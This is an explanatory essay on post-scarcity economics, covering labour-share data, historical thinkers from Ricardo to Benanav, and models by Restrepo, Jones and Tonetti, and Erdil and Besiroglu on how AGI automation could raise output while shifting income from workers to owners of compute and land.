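# Post-scarcity through full automation, and the loss of income on the way there

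## How people get income, and what post-scarcity would mean

Post-scarcity is a hypothetical state of an economy in which people can have plenty of most goods they want, cheaply or for free, with little human labour needed to produce them. Most writers expect machines to bring it about. Under full automation, machines can do every task in production, so output could grow far beyond what human workers could make, and the price of many goods could fall towards the cost of their materials, land and energy. But automation arrives unevenly. Under partial automation, machines do some tasks or run some sectors while people do the rest, and a worker can lose a wage long before rent or care gets cheaper. How much harm this would do depends on where people's incomes come from.

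### Wages, ownership and transfers

In a market economy, people get income by selling their work for a wage, by owning something that brings in money (a flat to let, shares, a patent, a robot), or by receiving a transfer, which is money that the state or a relative gives them without asking for work or property in return. Pensions and child benefit are transfers. Most people depend on transfers as children and in old age, and the great majority live on wages in between. Machines compete with workers and add to the income of whoever owns the machines. The state funds its transfers by taxing wages, property or spending, so if wages shrink, it has to collect more from owners to keep transfers up.

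The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages and other compensation. In rich countries it has long been roughly 60 percent. DBnomics' *Adjusted wage share* (2023) gives averages of 59.0 percent of GDP for Austria, 60.5 for Belgium and 57.8 for Australia. Most of the rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and firms, or is spent replacing worn-out equipment.

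The exact figure depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed. A shopkeeper's income is part wage and part return on the shop, and nobody can observe the split. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. If employees receive 50% of GDP and work 90% of all hours, labour's share is 50% divided by 0.9, or about 56%. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), which uses data from the International Labour Organization, also includes the labour income of the self-employed, and measures that leave it out are lower.

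The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put workers' share of US output at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). A narrower Commerce Department measure, which divides workers' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, the Main Street Independent (2026) reports. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of American income went to workers. These figures don't identify the cause of the drop, and a falling share doesn't necessarily mean falling pay. If output doubles while the share drops from 60 to 50 percent, workers' total pay still rises by two-thirds.

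Real income is what a person's money income can buy at current prices, so it can rise even when pay falls, provided prices fall faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts for prices when it reports real hourly compensation, which fell by 0.1 percent for American workers over the four quarters to mid-2026 because prices rose slightly more than compensation did. The hope of abundance depends heavily on this idea, since cheap goods raise the real income even of people with very little money. The size of the gain depends on what those people buy, so cheap televisions do little for a household that spends most of its money on rent.

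Machines usually take over a job task by task rather than all at once. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A hospital nurse measures blood pressure, writes notes, checks doses, lifts patients and sits with frightened people, and software may write the notes years before any machine does the lifting. *Paradox of Abundance* (Autor, 2015) quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who worried about office automation in 1965 and listed tasks such as "sorting, filing, checking, calculating", which clerks, bookkeepers and secretaries all had in common. A worker who loses one task may be free to do more of the others, at the same pay or better. If she loses enough of them, she becomes a displaced worker, someone who loses a job or a large part of its pay because a machine has taken over its tasks.

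### Three senses of post-scarcity

Writers use "post-scarcity" for at least three conditions, which differ enormously in how hard they would be to reach. In the most modest, called post-scarcity of needs here, everyone can meet basic needs (food, water, shelter, medical care, schooling) with little human labour. In post-scarcity of goods, most of the things people buy also cost close to nothing. In post-scarcity of wants, nobody wants anything they cannot have.

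Tap water in a country with good pipes meets every criterion for post-scarcity. It meets a basic need, a small crew at a treatment works can supply a town, a glass costs a tiny fraction of a penny, and hardly anyone wants more than they have. But where there are no pipes, people still spend hours carrying water, and in a drought even rich households want more for the garden than they can have.

A free online encyclopedia is perhaps the best existing example of post-scarcity of goods, because one more reader costs almost nothing to serve. It is also free because volunteers write it without pay, so a price of zero does not prove that human labour is no longer needed. The encyclopedia matters for post-scarcity of needs only to the extent that schooling is a need. It falls a little short of post-scarcity of wants whenever a reader looks for an article that nobody has written.

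A house with a sea view shows how the three senses differ. Post-scarcity of needs requires a sound house, wherever it stands. Post-scarcity of goods does not require the view either, since "most goods" allows exceptions. Robots might put up the building for almost nothing, but the plot on the cliff would still go to the highest bidder or to whomever the council picked. Post-scarcity of wants is impossible if two families want the same plot.

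An hour with a human nurse is a harder case, because part of what the patient wants may be another person's time. If a machine can dress the wound and the patient is content with that, care can become cheap and post-scarcity of needs is within reach. If the patient wants a person, or the law requires one, an hour of care takes an hour of someone's time. If everyone wanted an hour a day with a nurse and each nurse worked an eight-hour day, one person in eight would have to be on duty as a nurse every day of the year. Better machines don't change that ratio as long as patients insist on a human being. Nurses' pay also has to keep up with pay elsewhere, which raises the price of care (economists call this the Baumol effect).

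So even full automation could not deliver post-scarcity of wants. The claims worth debating are about needs and goods. The claim about goods is limited, because most goods can be nearly free while the few that take up most of a poor household's budget stay expensive.

None of the three is the same as a society without work. People who met everyone's needs with a few hours of labour each would still be working. A country can also have millions out of work and no abundance. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) wrote of "the enormous anomaly of unemployment in a world full of wants". High average income is different again. Suppose ten people live off one bakery that makes 1,000 loaves a week. The owner keeps 910 and the other nine get 10 each, so the average is 100. If the bakery doubles its output and the owner keeps the increase, the average rises to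 200, but the other nine still get 10 each.

### From Ricardo to Benanav

The worry that machines could enrich a country and impoverish its workers is about two centuries old. English textile artisans who called themselves Luddites wrecked machinery in the early nineteenth century, and economists have mostly considered them mistaken. Ricardo was the most distinguished early exception. He had long held that workers dismissed from the stocking trade would find jobs elsewhere, because the capital that had paid them still existed and its owners would want to use it. He retracted this view in the chapter on machinery in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817.

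Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. His workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the necessaries, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages, down from £13,000. He is as rich as before, but he can employ fewer than half as many people. He has no reason to mind, because his profit depends on what Ricardo called the net produce, which is still £2,000. Employment depends on the gross produce, which has fallen from £15,000 to £7,500.

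The argument depends on the idea that employers pay wages out of an existing stock of necessities, which later economists dropped. Ricardo himself qualified the argument by noting that cheaper goods would let owners save more and so hire back some of the workers, and that real inventions come gradually, so they mostly affect how new savings are invested and seldom pull capital out of existing jobs. He also did not want the state to discourage machinery, because capital would then go abroad. A second case in the chapter looks more like modern automation, because output need not fall. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would produce more if he fed horses with the food that now supports fifty of them. He makes the switch, and the fifty men are redundant unless his income grows enough to employ them as well as the horses.

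Keynes took the opposite view of the long run. He used the term technological unemployment for the joblessness that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, and that the struggle for subsistence, which he called the economic problem, might be solved or at least close to solution. His prediction rests on a distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them puts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable, since they grow as the general standard of living rises. Keynes expected abundance to satisfy the absolute needs, so his forecast is about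 post-scarcity of needs. Relative needs are another reason why post-scarcity of wants is out of reach, because people cannot all be better off than their neighbours.

Keynes attached two conditions to his forecast, no important wars and no important increase in population, and neither held in the following decades. He still got a good deal right. He thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the human effort they had taken, and American agriculture went further than that. Autor recounts that it employed 41 percent of the workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, while the proportion of the population in work rose over the century as women took paid jobs. The fifteen-hour week, which Keynes imagined as a way to share out the remaining work, has not arrived, and people have taken much of the productivity gain as more goods.

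By the second half of the century, some radicals thought the means of abundance already existed. The American anarchist Murray Bookchin announced "the threshold of a post-scarcity society", by which he meant a sufficiency in the means of life without grinding daily toil. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, Bookchin (1971) pointed to machines that make machines and devices that outdo human hands, and he blamed capitalism for keeping people poor and overworked despite them. He refused to define post-scarcity by the quantity of goods, which he thought as absurd as describing a living organism as a quantity of chemicals. For him, scarcity included the insecurity that class rule creates, so ending it meant abolishing private property, distributing goods by need and rotating the remaining work. This definition includes a political programme. Keeping the two separate is clearer, since a society might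 have the goods and still fail to share them. But Bookchin was right that machines alone do not determine who gets the output.

The British writer Aaron Bastani gave the idea its best-known recent slogan, "fully automated luxury communism". Bastani (2020), in *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*, traces it to a passage in Karl Marx's notebooks, the "Fragment on Machines". Competition forces capitalists to cut costs, so they keep replacing workers with machines and unintentionally reduce the labour needed for production to a minimum. Capitalism uses the saved labour to make more things, but another system could turn it into free time. Bastani adds that information, labour, energy and resources are all becoming permanently cheaper, and he expects this to satisfy creative desires as well as essential wants. In its broadest form, this would be post-scarcity of wants, and the house on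 the cliff is an obstacle to it.

Both writers put technology near the centre, but the historian Aaron Benanav thinks this gets the order wrong. In *Necessity and Freedom*, he observes that many of the original theorists of post-scarcity, from Thomas More in 1516 to Marx and Peter Kropotkin, proposed pooling the necessary work, sharing it among everyone and leaving people the rest of their time, rather than waiting for machines to do everything. W. E. B. Du Bois put the necessary work at "three to six hours" per person. Benanav therefore starts from a world in which everyone has healthcare, education and welfare, and then asks what technical changes it would need. His objection is sound for post-scarcity of needs, which does not require automating every human task. But he would replace private property and money with planned cooperation, and he concedes that central planning, the large-scale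 attempt people remember, was economically irrational and filled warehouses with shoddy products.

### The paradox of abundance

Ricardo's capitalist harms his workers by producing less for them to live on. Autor, a labour economist at MIT, describes a threat that comes from producing more, which he calls the paradox of abundance. Most people in a market economy get their income mainly from their labour, which earns money because it is scarce. An employer pays a driver well when drivers are hard to find and nothing else can drive the van. Once a machine can do the same driving for £3 an hour, an employer who can get the machine has no reason to pay a person more than that. Society as a whole is richer because it gets its deliveries for less, but the driver is poorer unless he owns part of the machine or receives a transfer. Autor argues that technology threatens welfare by making labour plentiful,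 and that people who have labour to sell but no capital "might have no means of making an adequate living".

In 2015, Autor thought there were signs that labour had already become less scarce. The labour share had fallen by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points a decade in the United States, Japan, China and Germany between 1975 and 2010. Among American men working full time, real weekly earnings fell between 1979 and 2012 by about 15 percent for those with only a high-school diploma and by more than 25 percent for those who had dropped out of high school. Employment also fell in both groups, which makes it unlikely that they were choosing leisure because they could afford it. But Autor noted that nobody had yet linked the falling labour share directly to machines replacing workers.

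In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Benanav instead blames the weak demand for labour on the slowdown in economic growth since the 1970s, as industrial capacity outgrew demand around the world and nothing replaced manufacturing as a source of growth. He argues that industries had always shed workers, but the wider economy no longer created jobs at a matching pace. His evidence predates present AI systems, so it is more relevant to the decades behind Autor's figures than to the next one. Still, it means that a fall in the labour share before the 2020s is, on its own, poor evidence that automation was already displacing people in general. Autor's mechanism does not depend on that history, because it requires only machines that are cheap, plentiful and good enough at the tasks people are now paid to do.

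Workers can lose income while automation is still partial, before the things they need have become cheap. A household might live on £2,000 a month, spending £1,300 on rent, childcare and the care of a parent, and £700 on things that machines can make. If those goods become free but the household's pay falls to £1,000 over the same years, it will be £300 short every month, even though the economy produces more than ever. Housing might be free in thirty years, but the household has to pay rent now. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while people still do most of the nursing, building and childcare. If pay falls first for work that machines can do, and prices fall last for things that people still have to provide, such shortfalls could last for years. How many households face them depends on who owns the machines and what transfers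 the state is willing to pay.

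## The argument from full automation to abundance

The argument that full automation would bring abundance has five premises:

1. Machines can do every task that growth needs.
2. Machines can make more machines.
3. No input that machines cannot reproduce, such as land, caps output at a low level.
4. The output is what people want.
5. People have a claim on the output.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should expect post-scarcity of needs, and probably of goods. But an economy could satisfy every premise about production and still leave most people poor, so each premise needs its own support.

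### Feasible automation and actual automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all the work. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of the AI company Anthropic's economic advisory council. He assumes that compute, the stock of computing resources available to run AI systems, grows without limit. He also assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. For physical jobs, the computer controls machinery, and Restrepo counts the energy this uses as part of compute.

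In the model, a computer needs a certain amount of compute to match one unit of each kind of human work. That amount is infinite for work that nobody knows how to automate, and AGI makes it finite for all work. Everything can then be automated, but firms automate a kind of work only when they have no better use for the compute. A system that matched the world's best therapists might be possible but need so much compute that its owners would rather use that compute to run a power grid.

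*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published reply to Restrepo, cites an estimate that employing people for tasks computer vision can already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate is from 2024 and concerns one kind of system, so it is more useful for illustrating the gap between what can be automated and what is worth automating than for predicting how long that gap will last.

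Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. He calls work supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. He lists energy, food, shelter, logistics, science and policing as likely bottlenecks, and suggests that hospitality, literature, crafts, customer support and academic economics are supplementary.

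Firms eventually automate every bottleneck. Suppose computers generate all the electricity and people drive all the lorries. As compute grows, electricity becomes more plentiful while the amount of driving stays the same, so an extra lorry-load becomes more valuable, until it is worth more than the compute a self-driving lorry would use. Restrepo argues that Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which trading partners gain by specialising, doesn't protect the drivers, because it doesn't require both partners to specialise completely. A partner with enough resources makes both goods, as computers would with enough compute. Supplementary work doesn't keep rising in value in this way, so people may keep some of it permanently.

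The argument for abundance therefore holds even if machines don't do everything. Thompson and colleagues show that it requires even less automation than Restrepo assumes. Machines only have to master a set of tasks that is enough, on its own, to make output grow without limit. That set can exclude work such as professional sport, where people pay to watch humans compete.

### Why output becomes a sum

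Suppose a town lives on delivered meals. Each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of driving, and the town has 100 workers who can do either. Before AGI, 50 of them cook and 50 drive, so they deliver 50 meals an hour, or half a meal per worker.

AGI then arrives with 1,000 units of compute. Replacing an hour of cooking takes 2 units and replacing an hour of driving takes 3, so a meal made entirely by machine takes 5. The workers should all drive, because that saves more compute per hour. This saves 300 units in total, so the town has the equivalent of 1,300 units, enough for 260 meals.

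The same reasoning works for any number of tasks, provided that all work is bottleneck work, so that computers end up doing some of everything. For a single task, let l be the human work that goes into it, q the compute, and a its price in compute. The amount of work done is

l + q/a = (q + al)/a

In the bracket on the right, workers count as extra compute, at a units for each unit of their work. Since compute can move freely between tasks, output depends only on the total of these brackets, which is all the machine compute plus all the compute that workers save. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Doubling the total therefore doubles output too, so output is proportional to the total. It is highest when workers do whichever of their tasks saves the most compute. If Q is the machine compute, H the compute that workers save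 in this way, and A the output from one unit of compute, then output Y is

Y = A × (Q + H)

In the town, A is one-fifth of a meal, and 1/5 × (1,000 + 300) = 260.

Before AGI, output is typically closer to the product of labour and compute, since a faster computer is of little use without people to do the rest of the job. Afterwards, output is the sum of what labour and compute each contribute. If every worker in the town stayed at home, it would still get 200 meals. Restrepo's title refers to this change. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy nobody would miss them. When some work is supplementary, the formula gains another term for what people contribute there, and that term is always smaller than the value of the compute needed to replace them.

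If the town's compute doubles to 2,000 units, output rises to 460 meals. As compute grows, its contribution to output becomes much larger than that of people, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute, with no other technical progress.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, accepts that machines might one day do every task but expects the last few tasks to be automated to hold the economy back for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls these tasks weak links. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included the spread of electrification, engines and the internet.

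Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the idea. Their central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, just as unlimited cooking delivers no meals without drivers. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

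(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work makes up perhaps a third of the economy. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making cognitive work infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth.

These gains are small partly because the formula assumes that the other tasks keep the same workers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lets workers and equipment move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which changes the exponent to 1/(1 − σ). The table shows output under both formulas for the same cases, as a multiple of its starting level.

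| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

This table shows most of the disagreement about how much partial automation could produce. Over a year or two, few accountants can become electricians, so the low figures are more realistic. Over decades people retrain, or their children choose other jobs, and Jones and Tonetti allow for this in their long-run model. Nobody knows σ for tasks in general. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, but they base that range on studies of how capital substitutes for labour across the whole economy. All the figures in the table also assume infinite productivity on the automated tasks, so they overstate what automation could produce.

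If people have to do 5 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. That would rule out endless rapid growth but not necessarily abundance, since 72 times today's output is a great deal even if it then grows slowly. But a household may need the remaining tasks done more than it needs another seventy-fold increase in everything else. Jones and Tonetti mention sitting through a confused night with a dementia patient, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

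They also simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is an artefact of a model without land or energy, but the order of events is informative because growth explodes only once machines take over the last weak links.

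The calibration depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had taken them over. In their main results, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at tasks in American private business. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

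In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects to the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which a single stock of ideas improves all tasks together. Coey argues that firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough is most valuable, and that a single stock cannot represent AI research that mainly improves AI. Coey would also add digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, since slow-growing human labour is the main limit on growth in the model. These are good reasons to expect faster growth than in the first simulation, though Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in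 research, describes one recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Other economists doubt that machines will ever remove the last bottlenecks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is verification, because someone has to check what AI agents have done, and unchecked work can look valuable while it damages the rest of the economy. If machines can learn to check one another reliably, verification is just another task that takes a lot of compute. If only people can do it, growth depends on how much they can check, and Restrepo's assumption fails. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a similar point about physical work. If even one essential physical task stays impossible for machines, human labour persists however much compute there is. If compute stops growing at some ceiling, human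 labour can persist even when machines could do every task, because automating one of them may take too much compute.

The premise that machines can do every task needed for growth is plausible in the long run but unproven. Even partial success would produce far more than today's economy does, but the gains depend heavily on which tasks remain and how easily people can move into them.

### Machines that make machines

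Restrepo assumes that compute grows and does not explain what pays for it. An economy today can invest in more factories but it can't invest in more adult workers, so each extra factory is harder to staff. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that this limit disappears once a machine can do a worker's job, because the economy can then spend its output on more workers. In their simplest model, which has no technical progress at all, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if one machine worker costs less than

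$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is now the fraction of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated in 2023 that a machine worker would cost about $15,000 if its software were as efficient as the human brain. At that price, saving 20 percent is enough, and many countries have saved that much.

The result depends heavily on the price of a machine worker. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, which is within the range of estimates they cite, the economy would have to save everything it made. The $15,000 also excludes a body. They price an industrial robot at about $100,000, and adding one to every machine worker would raise the required saving rate to 83 percent. But many jobs need no robot, and the prices of computation and robots should both fall. Abundance also doesn't require growth of 30 percent a year. At 5 percent, output still rises more than a hundredfold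 in a century.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper as fast as it did. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018, as components shrank towards the size of atoms. The graphics chips used for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and once both kinds of progress run out, doubling computing power doubles its cost.

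The price of machine intelligence is still falling quickly. Taylor (2026), in *summer 2026 journal of economic perspectives freely available online*, reprints the abstract of a study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, who found that it has dropped roughly a thousandfold. Better algorithms and competition between suppliers probably account for much of the drop, so it is weak evidence about chip progress. The premise can still hold if chip progress stops, because if machines did all the mining, chipmaking and building, they could keep adding data centres of the existing kind for as long as they had land, energy and materials.

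AGI could also do research. In an extension of Restrepo's model, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy that makes 1/β about 0.32, so compute growth of 10 percent a year would give output growth of about 13 percent. Restrepo's model has no runaway growth because it takes the growth of compute as given. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth keeps accelerating because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30 percent a year by the end of this century.

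### Land, energy and materials

Output cannot grow forever on one planet, so abundance depends on how far output can grow before it reaches a limit. Erdil and Besiroglu compare current use of energy and land with the amount available. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people consume. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold. If land use grew in proportion to output, growth of 30 percent a year would use all the habitable land in about 16 years.

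An economy just ten times its present size would more than meet everyone's needs, so these limits are a much bigger problem for endless growth than for post-scarcity of needs. But the calculation treats every farm and forest as a building site, and a square kilometre of desert as equal to one in central London. Compute is limited too. Restrepo cites 10^54 operations per second as a long-run possibility, against 10^21 today, which is an increase of 33 factors of ten. A thousandfold increase in energy would provide only 3 of them, and the rest would have to come from more efficient computing or from energy that never reaches the Earth.

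Materials are a problem for the additive formula itself as well as for what it predicts about the distant future. Under constant returns to labour and compute, doubling both doubles output, but twice as many cooks and drivers won't deliver twice as many meals from the same farmland. Thompson and colleagues name rare earth minerals as an input that work alone cannot easily produce. They note that Restrepo's results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

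Even if scarce inputs don't stop growth, their owners can take much of the gain. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply, such as land. Automation raises the rent on the fixed good exactly when it reduces people's total spending on the automated one. Suppose a household spends £700 a month on things that machines can make, and their prices fall by 90 percent. If it buys the same things as before, it has £630 left over. If its neighbours also have an extra £630 and they all want to live near the same station, they bid up the rent. If they instead buy ten times as many machine-made goods, they have nothing extra to spend on housing, and rents don't change. Most households would do something in between. Cheap goods can therefore leave a tenant little better off, particularly once the tenant has no room for more clothing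 and furniture.

In the same model, a fixed stock of compute earns a lasting rent, as land does, only if people's demand for it stays high enough to use all its capacity.

### Whether people want the output

Restrepo's measure of output combines two steps, from work to goods and from goods to people's welfare. Constant returns may be a fair assumption for the first step, but Thompson and colleagues doubt that it fits the second. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment. If an economy doubled everything it makes today, it would have twice as much bread and twice as many bus tickets, but people whose incomes doubled wouldn't choose to buy twice as much of everything.

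People can also have enough of something. This satiation lowers the growth that Restrepo's model predicts, but it helps the case for abundance, because production can fully meet a need that has a limit, such as the need for insulin. If post-scarcity means meeting everyone's needs, satiation is close to being the goal.

Positional goods will stay scarce even under full automation, because their value depends on having more than other people or a better place than they have. Examples are the front row at a concert and a degree from the most selective university. Machines can build more concert halls, but each has only one front row. Keynes's relative needs are of this kind. This scarcity doesn't undermine the argument for post-scarcity of needs, except where people need a positional good to get something basic, as when the only decent school takes pupils from the most expensive streets.

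Some of what people want is human contact. Restrepo thinks that enough compute could usually make up for its absence, and he asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. Most probably wouldn't, but the example favours his view because the parents want a cure above all. Thompson and colleagues add that once people's basic needs are met, they may come to want work itself as an outlet for creativity and learning. If so, full automation would take away something they want.

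### Who can claim the output

Workers' claim on the output comes from wages, and in Restrepo's model wages depend on compute. Once computers do some of every task, nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have the same work done by machine. In the town, an hour of driving saves 3 units of compute, each worth a fifth of a meal, so a driver earns 0.6 of a meal however large the economy becomes. The labour share is therefore at most

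H/(Q + H)

where H is again the compute value of all human work and Q is machine compute. If the two are equal, labour gets at most half of income. If machine compute is 99 times as large, labour gets at most 1 percent. As compute grows without limit, the share falls towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of computing resources.

That point could be decades away. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for one human brain, which puts eight billion brains at 8 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^27, at least 80,000 times his figure for all the world's computers. Compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace computers would take 44 to 62 years to match eight billion brains. If compute doubled every year, they would take 16 to 23 years. These estimates are rough, because a computer may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same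 job.

In the town, labour's share drops from 23 to 13 percent when compute doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, but the workers still earn 60 meals between them, up from 50 before AGI. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

The proof uses a hypothetical no-AGI zone, where a small group of workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce produces exactly as people did before AGI. With constant returns, the group's output equals what such a group earned then. The rest of the economy loses what these workers had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their present wages. Restrepo assumes that competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available resources, so moving the group into the zone cannot raise total output. The loss must therefore be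 at least as large as the zone's output, which means present wages are at least as high as the old ones. In the town, ten workers who left to form a zone would make 5 meals an hour, and the rest of the town would lose 6.

The guarantee covers total wages, so individuals can still lose. Suppose fifty of the town's workers can only cook and fifty can only drive, and before AGI each earned half a meal. Afterwards a driver earns 0.6 and a cook 0.4. The total is unchanged, but each cook earns a fifth less. The guarantee also compares wages only with those in a world that has no automation by compute. Thompson and colleagues point out that workers today already benefit from partial automation, so the proof doesn't show that they would gain from moving to full automation. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job. Restrepo's own account of the transition,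 which can be gradual or sudden, includes abrupt losses for particular groups.

The proof breaks down if anything besides compute and skill is scarce. Suppose each meal in the town also needs a plot of farmland, and there are 260 plots. Before AGI, the town used 50 of them and land was free. With 2,000 units of compute, the town could make 460 meals, but it has land for only 260. An extra worker now adds no meals, so wages fall to zero and the landowners take all 260 meals. The workers cannot go back to making their 50 meals without AGI either, because they would need 50 plots, and the rent on those is now 50 meals.

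The town is an extreme case, because extra care cannot make a plot yield another meal. With more flexible production, wages would stay above zero but could still fall below half a meal. Restrepo acknowledges the problem and gives two replies. The first is that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which is probably true of energy but much less true of land where people want to live. The second is that wages and rents combined still rise, in the town from 50 meals to 260, and he adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of society as a whole, but everyone is born with some capacity to work, whereas many people own no land, and a tenant gains nothing from higher rents.

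The same difficulty applies to income from compute. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, says that 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets (Lichtenberg 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*). Those people would receive little of the income that goes to computer owners unless the state passed some of it on. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies could acquire overwhelming political power and that wages might then stop matching what workers contribute, which could make such transfers necessary. Jones is more hopeful. He notes in his slides on the same subject that rich countries already redistribute a lot, and that if AI changes everything, there will be an enormous amount to redistribute.

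The case for very large output is therefore fairly strong, even if weak links delay it and land limits it, but the case that people will have a claim on that output is much weaker. In the model, someone without property can claim output only by earning a wage, and the guarantee on wages fails once land is scarce. The town with 260 plots produces more than five times as many meals as before AGI, but whether the workers eat depends on what the landowners or the town council decide to give them.

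## Why services that people still provide can stay expensive

Like land, services that people still perform, such as nursing, teaching or hairdressing, can stay expensive after machines have made most goods cheap. The price of these services depends mostly on what the people who provide them earn. Their pay depends on what other jobs they could take and how many other people want their jobs.

### Three reasons why a service stays human

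Services most often stay expensive today because machines can't do the work yet. A home carer may have to help a heavy, frightened man out of the bath, which is hard for a robot because every patient and bathroom is different. This obstacle will probably shrink as machines improve, but nobody knows how fast. Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) cites a median forecast by AI researchers that labour will be fully automated soon after 2100. AI has advanced fastest at work done on a computer, so it may take over giving advice long before robots can take over bathing patients.

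The law reserves other services for people, however good the machines are. Judges and jurors are human, and a licensed doctor or lawyer often has to take responsibility for the work. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discussed this with Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026. He pointed out that a law firm's clients also pay for someone to be accountable for the result. Trammell called such barriers "transitional". He argued that societies have reorganised their politics many times, and that those that hand more of their politics to efficient AI systems would tend to out-compete the rest.

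His view has some historical support. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, until England gave up the bans. They think regulation could delay the economic effects of AI but is unlikely to hold them back for decades. But England was trying to keep its machines from foreigners, and smugglers are much harder to catch than a hospital that has replaced its nurses. A rule about who may provide care could therefore last a long time if voters like it.

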